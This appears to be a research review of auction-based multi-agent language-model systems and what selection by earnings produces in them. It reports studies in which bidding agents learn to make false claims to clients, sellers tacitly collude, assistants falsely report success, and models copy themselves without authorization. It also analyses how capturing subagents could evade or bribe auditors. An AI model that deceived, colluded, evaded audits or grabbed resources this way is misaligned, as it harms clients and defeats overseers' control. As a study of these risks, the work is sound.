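Each agent has to learn two things. The first is what winning is worth, which is the expected price of its output minus the cost of running its language model. The second is the fraction of that value to bid:

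bid = fraction × (expected resale price − running cost)

If an agent expects to sell its work for 90 cents and spend 5 cents doing it, winning the work is worth 85 cents to it. If its closest rival bids 80 cents, the agent can win by bidding 95% of the 85 cents, or 80.75 cents, and keep 4.25 cents. It would lose if it bid 90%, or 76.5 cents.

An agent sees only whether it won. The method that worked best, mirror descent, slightly lowers the fraction it bids after each win and raises it after each loss, so the bid stays near the lowest amount that wins. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did worse because it compares each result with the agent's average profit. Suppose an agent used to make 20 cents on a typical task, but its rivals now bid so high that it can make only 5. If it tries a higher bid, it earns 5 cents if it wins and nothing if it loses. Both are below its average,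 so PPO lowers the bid when it should raise it.

A third method, Thompson sampling, bases each bid on a random guess around the estimated winning price. Even if the estimate is perfect, half of these guesses are too low. In the translation market described below, low guesses often broke the chain when each step had only two competitors, but not when it had four.

### How a single buyer starves a chain

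Bid shading becomes destructive if a step has only one buyer. Gemp and colleagues simulated a network of translators that shows how the damage spreads. Each completed task earns a $1 reward. Translating directly from French to English costs 50 cents, while going through Spanish costs 1 cent for each of the two steps. The best route from French to Korean goes through Spanish and English and costs 4 cents.

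If only one agent can turn English into Korean, it has no reason to offer more than a token amount for the English text, so the agents before it can't cover their costs. The following example assumes that a rival's costs are 20% higher than the winner's, and that the winner bids just enough to beat it. All figures are in cents:

| Step | Winner's cost | Price paid, no rival | Profit, no rival | Price paid, one rival | Profit, one rival |
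|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to Spanish | 1 | about 0 | −1 | 95.2 | 0.2 |
| Spanish to English | 1 | about 0 | −1 | 96.4 | 0.2 |
| English to Korean | 2 | about 0 | 98 | 97.6 | 0.4 |

When the agents have rivals, all three make a small profit. Without rivals, the last agent keeps nearly the whole reward until the first two go bankrupt and it has nothing left to buy. The prices also lead to the cheaper route, because the direct translator from French to English would spend 50 on its work and receive 97.6 for it, so it can't bid more than 47.6 for the French text.

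In the simulation, failures also spread between routes. A language could have two possible buyers, but only one led toward the target, so the other bid nothing. When a starved translator left the market, the agents that had sold to it lost a buyer, and some then had only one buyer too. Eventually every route failed. The last agent in a chain can cause all of this by making the bid that is best for itself, without any collusion or flaw in the reward.

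A platform can limit the problem by entering its own bidder, as a supermarket sells store brands to hold down suppliers' markups. Trivedi and colleagues propose this for auctions among AI models. In the translation market, a house translator that can translate English into Korean for 5 cents could bid up to 95 cents, so any rival would have to pay at least that much to win.

The same researchers also calculate how reliable the competition needs to be in a single first-price auction. Suppose that on 90% of tasks, a certain number of models each value the task at 90% or more of the average top value. With two such models, the guaranteed efficiency stays at the general minimum of 63%, but it rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen. These are worst cases, and the losses were often much smaller when the researchers simulated auctions with data on how real models perform on different prompts.

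### The news market and its assessor

In their largest test of information gathering, Gemp and colleagues invented 1,000 corporate scandals and divided the documents among four databases: an encyclopedia, technical journals, news media and social media. Two publisher agents competed to search each database, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones, and sales agents wrote the final answers. The questions required several searches in sequence. For example, a social media post might name an executive, a news story would link that executive to a safety study, and the study would contain the figure needed to answer the question.

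For comparison, a single agent with access to all four databases alternated between reasoning and searching. Success rates for the market cover the last 100 tasks of training:

| Method | Correct answers | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| Market of small models, PPO bidding | 40.0% | 0.053 |
| Market of small models, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 |
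| Single agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 |

The better market scored within about five points of the larger model at a tenth of the cost. With the wrong bidding method, the same agents did worse than one small model working alone.

A central assessor, another language model, reads the question and everything found so far, and rates each agent's likely usefulness from 0 to 10. The agents don't read the task themselves to decide how much to bid. The bidding network is little more than a table that assigns a value to each possible score. The assessor's instructions also contain much of the workflow. They require it to rate the sales agent 0 or 1 until the necessary facts are available, and to rate the databases that hold the missing facts 8 or more.

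The auction still has some effect, because two publishers with the same score can learn to bid differently. Narrow queries worked better in this market, and the agents that used them attracted higher prices. But much of the decision about who acts next is made centrally, as it would be under an orchestrator. The assessor also accounted for nearly half the market's cost.

The assessor's share of the cost was even larger on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two of ten paragraphs. The market got 85.0% right, almost the same as a single small model at 84.8%, but cost eight times as much, with more than 90% of that going to the assessor. Gemp and colleagues list the assessor among the limitations of their design, and they have not tested the design against malicious bids or collusion.

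### Hiring instead of reselling

Other recent designs use a form of procurement in which a buyer announces a job and suppliers offer to do it, so agents do not have to buy unfinished work from one another. In *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), contractors win jobs at auction and can subcontract parts of them. According to Gemp and colleagues, one central model in this system estimates the value of the work, while the bidders estimate only their own costs. Credit follows the tree of contracts, whereas in a chain of resales it depends on what the next agent will pay.

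*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes a single auction round in which model providers bid before the work starts and the buyer settles payment after evaluating the result. *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes auctions among hubs of agents, modeled on the exchanges that sell online advertising.

*Agora* (2026) goes further toward central control by calculating the bids itself. It estimates each agent's chance of success, corrects the estimate for known errors, raises it to a power no greater than 1, and then adjusts for the agent's price and speed. If the power is 0.5, an improvement from 50% to 60% adds 0.07 to the score, while one from 95% to 99% adds only 0.02, so a slightly more reliable but more expensive model rarely wins. The agents have no profit to pursue and therefore no reason to shade their bids, but the result depends on the accuracy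 of the central estimates.

In *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, Constantine, Pan and Ganesh are testing a market of theorem-proving agents that keeps selection by profit and loss. The results so far are preliminary.

### Models that misprice their own work

Asking agents to price their own work makes sense only if they know something about it that the buyer doesn't. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, use a simple model to show what such knowledge could be worth. In their example, a finished task is worth 10. A cheap agent costs 1 and can do half of all tasks, a better one costs 4 and can do 80%, and their successes are independent. The buyer nets an average of 4 per task whether it always uses the cheap agent, always uses the better one, or runs both. If each agent knows in advance whether it can do the task, the buyer can hire the cheap one whenever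 it is able and the better one when only that one is able, which raises the average to 6.9.

To find out whether models have this knowledge, Fradkin and Krishnan gave six of them 93 programming tasks, each a real problem reported in open-source software. Before each attempt, the model estimated its chance of success and how many tokens it would need. A simulated auction then turned those estimates into bids. Three of the models solved exactly the same share of tasks:

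| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |

The auction set each bid at the payment that would let a model break even, given a penalty of $2 for failure:

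bid = (token cost + 2 × chance of failure) / chance of success

Ignoring the small token cost, a model that expects to succeed 63.2% of the time needs $1.16, while one that expects to succeed 92.9% of the time needs only $0.15. At the true rate of 80.6%, both should ask for $0.48. A model won if its bid was below a random price limit between $0 and $1, so GPT-5.2 at its average confidence would have bid too high to win any auction. It earned $0.006 per task, but could have earned $0.385 if it had known which tasks it could solve.

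Fradkin and Krishnan then told each model how often it had succeeded on the other tasks and how far off its predictions had been. This cut the average error in predicted success from about 11 percentage points to 6. Average profit did not improve, because a model can predict its overall success rate accurately without being able to predict which tasks it will fail. Newer models have since replaced these six and may predict their own success more accurately.

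Most of the other designs do not rely on such self-reports. Economy of Minds sets its agents' bids by a rule and removes agents that go bankrupt by bidding too much, while the DeepMind agents learn values from past payments. In one procurement system, agents estimate only their costs, not whether they will succeed, but Gemini's estimate of its token use was too low by a factor of 31.

### Markets against central routers

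Fradkin and Krishnan also ran the most direct comparison between a market and a central planner. On 50 of the programming tasks, they compared having six models bid for the work with having a single model read the task descriptions and assign each task to one of the six. The central planner solved 27 tasks and the market solved 23. But an earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so two identical runs differed by more than the two methods did. Giving bidders their own track records raised the market's result to 28, which is also within the variation between runs.

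The comparisons that favor markets are less evenly matched. In the news test, the bidders had learned from many earlier tasks, while the single agent had only its written instructions. In another test, the DeepMind team used auctions to decide whether to submit a solution to an Olympiad-level mathematics problem or keep improving it. The auction reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a central controller that followed written instructions and used about the same amount of extra work. The difference was statistically significant, but again only the bidders had been trained, and a central router trained on the same rewards might have closed the gap. Qi and colleagues' comparison with OpenEvolve is fairer in this respect, because both systems improved through repeated attempts.

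None of these experiments was large enough to test the argument that a central orchestrator becomes a bottleneck as the number of agents grows. The science population in Economy of Minds had between 10 and 17 agents, which a single model could easily track. A market of that size also has overhead, since every agent has to check its wake-up condition before each step.

The case for markets is stronger when agents belong to different owners who will not reveal their data or costs to a planner. When one developer owns all the agents, other improvements may matter more than how the system assigns work. In Fradkin and Krishnan's experiments, GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24 of the 50 tasks when it had to submit each attempt without testing its code. It solved 37 when it could use a command line, test its code and revise it.

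## What selection by earnings produces in populations of language models, 2025 and 2026

Economy of Minds copies its richest agents on the assumption that wealth reflects usefulness. Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how competition for income changes what language models do, and in several of them the profitable behavior was unwanted.

### A trait that nobody priced

The simplest of these experiments is the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, in which reworded copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when agents were charged for wrong answers, and fell from 37% to 10% when they were charged for tokens. In ten runs of each market, every population charged for wrong answers finished more accurate than every population charged for tokens.

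At the start, the two markets put about equal pressure on the agents. An average agent used about 310 tokens and was right 37% of the time, so it lost about 210 units a round in the token market and 215 in the accuracy market. With 1,000 units, it would last about five rounds in either. But the instructions that survived were very different. In the accuracy market they told agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations, while in the token market they included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The model that reworded the instructions had no information about the payment rules.

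The populations without money show the effect of rewording alone. Their average token use rose from 310 to 383, but neither this change nor the rise in accuracy was statistically significant. If rewording has a bias, it is toward longer working, and selection in the token market reduced token use to 160 despite it. Token use in the accuracy market ended at 443, not significantly above 383, so selection may not have caused the rise there.

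Accuracy collapsed in the token market because the model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 in the populations without money, so the market did not create it. A market that bankrupts agents for writing too much will also bankrupt most of the accurate ones. Biologists call traits correlated when selection on one also changes the other.

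This differs from an agent exploiting a flaw in its reward to earn reward without doing the task. A designer might stop that agent by reading its reasoning or hiding its score. Neither would help here, because the agents never saw a score and each one followed its instructions. The problem becomes visible only when someone compares the population with an earlier version of it.

The token market also eliminated most of the variety in the population. Of the 20 founding agents, an average of only 1.3 still had descendants in the last round, and in eight of the ten runs every survivor descended from a single founder. In the populations without money, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants, although just as many agents were replaced each round. The average in the accuracy market was 5.1. If the payment rule later changes, a population descended from one founder has less variation for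 selection to act on.

The token market paid 100 units for any answer, so a designer who wanted correct answers would presumably not use it. But paying only for correct answers would not be enough if the price were too low. Suppose a careful agent uses 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time, while a terse one uses 160 and is right 10% of the time, as in the final rounds of the two markets. With tokens still costing 1 unit each, their average profits per round would be:

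| Payment per correct answer | Careful agent | Terse agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −349 | −150 |
| 600 | 121 | −100 |

The careful agent does better only when a correct answer pays more than about 337. Paying for correct answers also requires someone to check them, which is easy in arithmetic but often impossible elsewhere.

Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and chose a task where they already expected accuracy to depend on token use. Their agents did not trade with each other, so the experiment shows what bankruptcy and copying can do by themselves, but not what happens when agents set prices or make deals.

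### How a cartel survives

Qi and colleagues prove a result about such deals. An agent that overbids on its own eventually goes bankrupt, but when several agents coordinate, a payment from one member to another leaves the group's total wealth unchanged. Leaving out rent, the total changes only through dealings with the outside:

change in group wealth = rewards + payments from outsiders − payments to outsiders − opening bids

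If every subgroup that might survive loses money on these dealings, all the members eventually go bankrupt. If some subgroup at least breaks even, it may persist or become a monopoly, and selection then acts on the cartel instead of on each agent.

Suppose agent A buys a draft from an outsider and sells it to agent B, who does nothing to it and sells it back. A then finishes the draft and collects a reward of 12:

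| Event | A | B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buys the draft from an outsider for 5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| B buys it from A for 20 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| A buys it back for 21 | −21 | +21 | 0 |
| A finishes it and collects the reward | +12 | 0 | +12 |
| Each pays rent of 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | +5 | 0 | +5 |

Both agents paid at least 20 for a draft that could earn only 12. An agent that did this without a partner would lose at least 8 each time. B contributes nothing and wastes a turn, but it can survive indefinitely because A's overpayment covers its rent. The two useless heuristics in Miller and Drexler's example also paid each other, but they went bankrupt because they had no outside income.

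Competition can still break up this pair when it trades with outsiders. If agent C could earn a reward of 15 by finishing the same draft and bid 14 for the draft, the pair would have to pay more than 14 for something that earns it 12. No payment between A and B could make up the loss. Without C, or if the reward came from a grader that A had learned to fool, the pair would survive.

The proof allows colluding agents to choose their bids, but each agent in the Economy of Minds experiments keeps one fixed bid. None of those experiments tested a cartel, so they do not show how easily one would form.

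### Learning to deceive

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that change their own behavior to win business. In each of 50 bidding contests, two agents competed for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limits. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders told it. A second copy of GPT-4o could see the profiles and counted false claims.

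After a contest, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models won between 2% and 10% of contests before the revision and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of their turns that contained a false claim also rose for every model, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

Even before the revision, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of contests. Their notes suggest that many of the later false claims were deliberate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its strategy without guidance about honesty, it explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns.

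Ying and colleagues also guided some agents toward honesty and others toward deception. They conclude that deceptive strategies transfer better to new contracts. Strategies that Qwen3-Max developed under deceptive guidance won all nine new contests, while those it developed under honest guidance won six.

But it is unclear how honest the second group was. Gemini won every contest under honest guidance, and the auditor counted more than five false claims per contest, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort. But they define the figure as a count of deceptive claims, so the experiment may not have included a truly honest competitor.

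They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which would mean that honest agents could not spread through a population of deceivers. Each agent made only one revision, which is not enough to establish that. The client had no way to check the work or refuse to rehire a bidder, so it could not develop the wariness that Miller and Drexler expected of buyers.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained language models to win over simulated audiences, which rewarded persuasiveness much as the token market rewarded brevity. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation nearly tripled. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to be truthful.

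### Price-fixing, price wars and false identities

Sellers can also profit at their customers' expense by keeping prices high. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) simulated markets in which two sellers followed shared strategic advice that another language model repeatedly revised. The sellers settled into stable tacit collusion, keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. The advice also worked in markets not used to develop it. An internal market could create similar conditions if one optimizer rewrites the instructions of all the subagents.

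Without shared advice, sellers may do the opposite. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, had five firms, all run by the same language model, sell identical goods for 365 simulated days. Each good cost the firm 1 unit, and each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. Over three runs with each model, the averages were:

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price relative to cost |
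|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut each other until they were selling at a loss. Most went bankrupt, and the survivors, now monopolists, raised their prices to more than three times cost. Surviving a price war showed only that a firm had outlasted its rivals.

Karten and colleagues then told some firms never to sell below cost. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, the bankruptcy rate fell to 7%. But when customers compared all five firms instead of three, more than 65% of firms failed, whichever model ran them. Competition usually brings prices closer to cost, but here too much of it left few sellers in the market.

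In a second market, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers. One dishonest agent controlled some of the sellers and described poor cars as good ones. When buyers' reviews ruined the reputation of one of its seller identities, the agent replaced it with a new one that had a good rating.

Buyers resisted the dishonest agent fairly well. When it controlled three of the twelve sellers, it took less than 5% of the revenue. With nine sellers, it took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. But buyers protected themselves partly by buying less, which also hurt honest sellers. Purchase offers fell from about ten per round to about six.

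Telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the dishonest agent's share of revenue by about 30% when it controlled half the sellers. In the first market, Karten and colleagues trained a small model to keep prices stable. As the model improved, the survival rate of untrained firms competing alongside it rose from 0% to 68%. The model trained against a fixed opponent, so it might do worse against firms that adapt to it.

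### Who grew rich in Diagon

The Diagon market is closer to the agoric proposals because its agents hire each other and the richest ones reproduce. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) started it with 25 agents, five from each of five model families, and gave each agent $1. In each round, every agent had to hire others for two tasks and could bid on other agents' tasks. After seeing the finished work, the customer could pay anything from half the bid to the full bid. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest one, and the copy received the removed agent's remaining money.

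Agents based on DeepSeek tended to become rich, while those based on Claude Haiku stayed relatively poor. Claude Haiku's output tokens cost about 13 times as much as DeepSeek's, so its agents paid more to think about each deal. They also asked for higher prices, typically bidding $4 to $5, against $2.50 for DeepSeek agents. The gap was not due to better work by DeepSeek, because an agent's own model made only the trading decisions, and all agents chose from the same set of Claude models to carry out the tasks.

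Under the payment rules, the quality of work had only a limited effect on a contractor's wealth. Customers paid an average of 98% of the bid for perfect work and 59% for work that failed completely. In the April 2026 version of the study, more than a third of all jobs failed completely. On a $4 bid, a contractor therefore earned about $1.55 more by succeeding than by failing. If doing the job properly raised its costs by more than that, failing was more profitable, at least until its reputation suffered.

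Customers had little reason to care about quality either. In the April version, a customer received the full outside reward for a task even if the work was useless. If the reward was $10 and the bid was $4, the customer kept $6 by paying in full and $8 by paying half, however good the work was. About 14% of adequate work earned less than 95% of the agreed price.

Wealth had a correlation of 0.44 with reputation, which a later version of the paper defines as the average share of the bid that an agent had paid as a customer. The correlation suggests that agents that paid reliably did well, but does not show that good contractors did.

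The outside reward also complicates the study's main comparison. Agents in the market became 3.2 times as wealthy as agents that did their own tasks, but the second group earned rewards in proportion to the quality of their work. The later version counts only the value of the work delivered. By that measure the market's advantage was still substantial, at 1.58 times as much value per completed task, and average quality was also higher.

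Liu and colleagues also tried stronger selection, replacing three agents every three rounds instead of one every six. Both quality and wealth fell. New agents inherit their parent's model and skills but have to build a reputation from nothing, so rapid turnover may have destroyed information the market needed.

In another test, trade between model families dropped sharply when Diagon's agents could see which family they were dealing with. Drexler and Miller had predicted that copies of the same program would help one another because evolution would favor such behavior, but Diagon's agents began to favor their own family simply because they could recognize its members.

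### From independent agents to parts of one system

These experiments involve two different processes. In selection, earnings determine which agents remain and which ones the system copies. In learning, an agent or a training program changes behavior in response to results:

| Experiment | What changes | What causes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | The mix of instructions in a population | Bankruptcy and copying |
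| Ying and colleagues | One agent's instructions | The agent's review of a past contest |
| Tian | Advice shared by two sellers | Revisions by another model |
| El and Zou | The model itself | Training on audience approval |
| Karten and colleagues | Prices and the number of firms | Pricing decisions and bankruptcy, without copying |
| Liu and colleagues | Agents' notes and the mix of agents | Memory, removal and copying |

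A designer can keep an agent from learning what pays by hiding results from it, but selection continues as long as the system keeps records of earnings. Learning can also be much faster than selection, as when Ying's agents changed their behavior after one contest. Economy of Minds uses both processes, copying rich agents and correcting the instructions of bankrupt ones.

Most of the evidence on deception comes from agents that represent separate businesses. The designer of an internal market has some advantages over the operator of a public one. The designer can record each new subagent's parent and make copies inherit the parent's reputation, so a dishonest subagent cannot escape its record by starting again under another name. The designer can also read every message and limit what each subagent knows.

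Shared ownership doesn't remove the other problems. A subagent that buys a report it cannot check is in the same position as the client in the bidding contests. Collusion may be easier inside one system, because the subagents often share a model and a single process may rewrite all their instructions. The token market is the closest of these experiments to an internal market, and its problems arose without separate owners or dishonesty.

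A subagent with the power to distribute work can also use it to earn more. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, placed six agents in each simulated world, with only three paid tasks a day. The agents needed the income to keep running, and they elected a leader. In some worlds the leader assigned the tasks, while in others the system assigned them at random. Leaders who controlled the assignments gave themselves more of the work, and the agents' balances became more unequal. Their control also had a benefit, since tasks went unassigned on fewer days.

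In four further worlds, running out of money no longer shut an agent down. The agents gave each other money only once, compared with 41 times in matching worlds where running out did shut them down. But they still competed for control of the tasks. They made 36 promises of access to work, and in five cases an agent traded its vote for such access.

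## Whether a long-lived AI with an internal market would drift toward resource capture

Hayek3 trained for about a week, and the arithmetic populations of 2026 lasted 25 rounds. In an AI system that ran on an internal market for years, small advantages would have much longer to compound. Nobody has run such a system, so the case for a drift toward resource capture rests on an argument with four steps:

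1. The system allocates compute, and chooses which subagents to copy, according to earnings.
2. Earnings measure service to the whole system imperfectly, so some subagents earn more than they contribute.
3. Those subagents turn the difference into more compute and more copies.
4. Over a long life, the subagents best at exploiting the difference come to hold most of the resources.

The first and third steps describe how many of these markets work, and nearly every experiment so far supports the second. The fourth is less certain, because it follows only if the gap between what subagents earn and what they contribute persists, and if nothing removes the subagents that profit from it.

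### Four kinds of gap

The failures in earlier markets fall into four groups, which need different remedies:

| Gap | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Unowned resources | A program gets extra turns on a processor by copying itself | An owner for every resource |
| Created money or credit | Eurisko's heuristics could assign value that nobody had paid for | Conservation of money |
| Mispriced outcomes | A market that paid for any answer and charged for tokens lost most of its accuracy | A better test of results |
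| Market power and coalitions | The only translator at one step pays almost nothing for the text it needs | Competing bidders |

The first two gaps are faults in the bookkeeping, and a designer can try to close them once, in the lowest layer of the software. Mispriced outcomes are harder to eliminate because they depend on the task. If a system that has been solving arithmetic problems starts writing legal advice, someone has to devise a new test, and that test will have its own flaws. Market power also changes as subagents come and go, so a step that four subagents compete to perform this month may have only one next month.

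A long-lived system would therefore keep opening new gaps while it closed old ones, and some would be hard to classify. For example, a subagent might fill a shared workspace with long reports that all the others must pay to read. It would be using the others' attention, a resource that nobody owns, and if the funder pays more for long reports, the outcome is also mispriced.

### How a small advantage compounds

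Suppose useful subagents increase their wealth by 5% a round and capturing subagents by 8%, and the capturing ones start with 1% of all wealth. After *n* rounds:

capturing wealth / useful wealth = (1/99) × (1.08/1.05)^*n*

After 100 rounds this ratio is about 0.17, so the capturing subagents hold 14% of the total. They pass half after about 163 rounds and hold 74% after 200. If a round took a day, they would have most of the wealth in less than six months. (Growth at these rates needs new money from outside rewards. If the total were fixed but the capturing subagents kept the same relative advantage, the shares would be the same.)

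The early stages would be easy to miss. If the capturing subagents started with a millionth of the wealth, they would need about 327 rounds to reach 1%, but only another 163 to reach half. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a mathematical comparison of several forms of evolution, also finds that natural selection can be extremely slow when the favored lineage is rare. Adaptation is faster when descendants inherit what their parents learned, and faster still when agents create and select their own variants, provided they learn well enough. The paper warns that faster adaptation would also lead AI systems sooner to whatever behavior a mistaken objective favors. In an internal market, a subagent that discovered a flaw in the grader might write instructions for exploiting it that other subagents then copied, which would skip most of the slow start.

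An operator who looked only at earnings could think the system was improving. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that selection without mutation steadily raises average fitness. In this example, a subagent's fitness is the growth rate of its wealth, and the average rises from 5.03% to 7.2% over 200 rounds.

The least realistic assumption is that capture keeps returning 8% a round. Suppose a flaw yields 100 units a round in total, however many subagents exploit it. Those subagents grow by 8% a round when they hold 1,250 units between them, but by only 5% when they hold 2,000. The useful subagents then grow faster, and the capturing subagents' share falls. A lasting drift therefore needs a flaw whose yield grows with the system, such as one in a grader that the system uses for all its work.

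### What an audit would have to catch

An audit can reverse the trend without catching many subagents at a time. Suppose that in each round an audit wipes out a capturing subagent's wealth with probability *p*. The group's wealth then grows on average by a factor of 1.08 × (1 − *p*), and its share shrinks when:

1.08 × (1 − *p*) < 1.05

This is true when *p* is greater than 1 − 1.05/1.08, or about 2.8%. From the same starting point of 1%, the average growth rates give these shares for the capturing subagents:

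| Chance that the audit catches each one per round | After 100 rounds | After 200 rounds | After 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 74% | 98% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

An audit that recognizes capture only half the time would have to examine about 5.6% of the subagents each round to reach the threshold. The threshold rises if capturing subagents grow faster. If they grew by 20% a round, the audit would have to catch 12.5% of them each round. At the original growth rates, an audit that mistakenly ruins 1% of useful subagents each round must catch more than 3.75% of the capturing ones, and the useful subagents' growth falls below 4%.

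These figures assume that capturing subagents don't get better at hiding. Suppose the audit catches 5% of them each round, but only 1% of a variant that gives up one percentage point of growth to hide better. The variant's wealth grows by about 5.9% a round on average, faster than a useful subagent's, so the drift resumes.

Evolutionary biologists expect such an AI to drift toward resource capture. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026) warns that any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so its cars passed and the tests did little to reduce pollution.

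Auditors could read every rule in one of Holland's systems. They can also read a language model's instructions, but those don't fully determine what the model will do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people must judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behavior, which limits testing for rare, catastrophic failures.

On the other hand, a long life gives a subagent more to lose. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) studies a personal assistant that works for one owner for a long time. Su compares this arrangement to employment and distinguishes it from a market. If the owner pays a bonus for each reported success and nobody checks the reports, the assistant does best by always reporting success. Su proves that the stronger the checks, the less the assistant has to value its future for sustained effort to be worthwhile. In simulations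 with 3,000 tasks, a system of audits, performance reviews and earned resources reduced the gaming rate from 33.3% to 11.5%.

Su built the response to incentives into the simulated assistant, so these results test the logic of the design rather than how language models behave. Deterrence also works only on subagents that anticipate the audit. The system can catch the others only after they have done some damage.

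### When auditors earn their living in the same market

Suppose a subagent that has captured resources holds 1,000 units of currency, and an auditor that exposes it earns a bounty of 10%, or 100. The subagent can offer the auditor 200 not to expose it. The auditor then earns twice the bounty, and the subagent keeps 800 instead of losing everything. Both agree to the payment and no money is created, so the payment follows Baum's rules of ownership, consent and conservation. If the system copies its richest auditors, lenient ones will multiply. Miller and Drexler saw the same problem in a heuristic that judged others and received a share of their gains.

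A larger bounty would create other problems. If the auditor kept everything it confiscated, no bribe could match the bounty, but the auditor would also profit from ruining an honest subagent. It would also have a reason to delay confiscation, because a holding of 1,000 that grows 8% per round reaches about 4,660 after 20 rounds. Rival auditors would make waiting riskier, unless they agreed to divide the market.

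A fixed fee removes these temptations, but auditors would earn just as much for careless work. If a tax on wealth funded the fee, the capturing subagents would supply 74% of the audit budget by round 200. A designer could instead pay the auditors from outside the market and secretly plant subagents that are known to be capturing. Auditors would earn money for finding them and lose money for accusing honest subagents. This would work until the auditors learned to tell planted cases from real ones, so people would still have to check whether they had.

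Hendrycks considers a related idea, an "AI Leviathan" in which cooperating AIs join forces against any AI that seeks too much power. Hendrycks notes that it works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined, and that the members might collude against people. The first limit is a reason to act early against capture in an internal market, because useful subagents can outspend a capturing group that holds 14% of the wealth but not one that holds 74%.

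### The case for trusting the rules

In this debate, only Miller, Drexler and Baum deal directly with markets in software, and Baum focuses on the parts of a single learning system. They can answer the drift argument by pointing out that compounding works against resource capture if the rules make capture unprofitable. A subagent that loses 1% a round while others gain 5% will have almost nothing relative to them after 200 rounds, however many rounds remain. Hayek3 offers some support, because its agents cooperated on hard problems when money was conserved and stopped cooperating when outside money leaked in.

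This case is convincing for unowned resources and created money. It is weaker for mispriced outcomes, because secure ownership can't correct a bad test, as with Eurisko's crew trick. Competition doesn't correct it either. If several subagents can fool the grader for a reward of 10, they will bid close to 10 for the chance. None of them will get rich, but the system will still use its compute to fool the grader, and the money will go to whichever subagents prepare the opportunity.

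The rules also have to be unbreakable. In 1988 it was reasonable to assume that a program couldn't perform an operation its designer had left out. Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which language models copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that ran them. Subagents with that ability might be able to alter the ledger.

### Whether evolution among AIs is a guide

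Hendrycks expects competition among AIs to favor selfish ones, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whatever their developers intended. His main argument concerns AIs deployed by competing companies and armies. An AI with the constraint "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will usually outcompete the other. The same reasoning applies to subagents, since one that is free to exploit a flaw in the grader can still do honest work whenever that earns more.

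One part of Hendrycks's paper discusses conflict inside a single system, though not markets. Hendrycks argues that an AI that delegates its goal to other AIs could have trouble similar to that seen in companies and the human gut. When a company delegates work to departments, each has an incentive to preserve itself and make the others depend on it. Gut bacteria help digest food, but they can multiply out of control and cause illness when antibiotics kill their competitors. The bacteria are a good analogy for a subagent that is useful only while it has rivals.

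In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their definition of evolvable AI includes systems whose components evolve, so it would cover an internal market, but their warnings mainly concern whole systems that replicate and compete with people for resources. They also think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals, because farmers selected for traits that did not make animals harder to control, while developers select for intelligence, which may help an AI deceive them. An internal market selects for skill at earning money, including skill at finding loopholes.

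In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) doubt that selection under human design works as Hendrycks describes. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Market competition can also favor safety, as it did in aviation, where customers and regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich are writing about AI systems that companies develop and sell. They think the important question is who controls reproduction, and they agree that it would be dangerous for AIs to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money.

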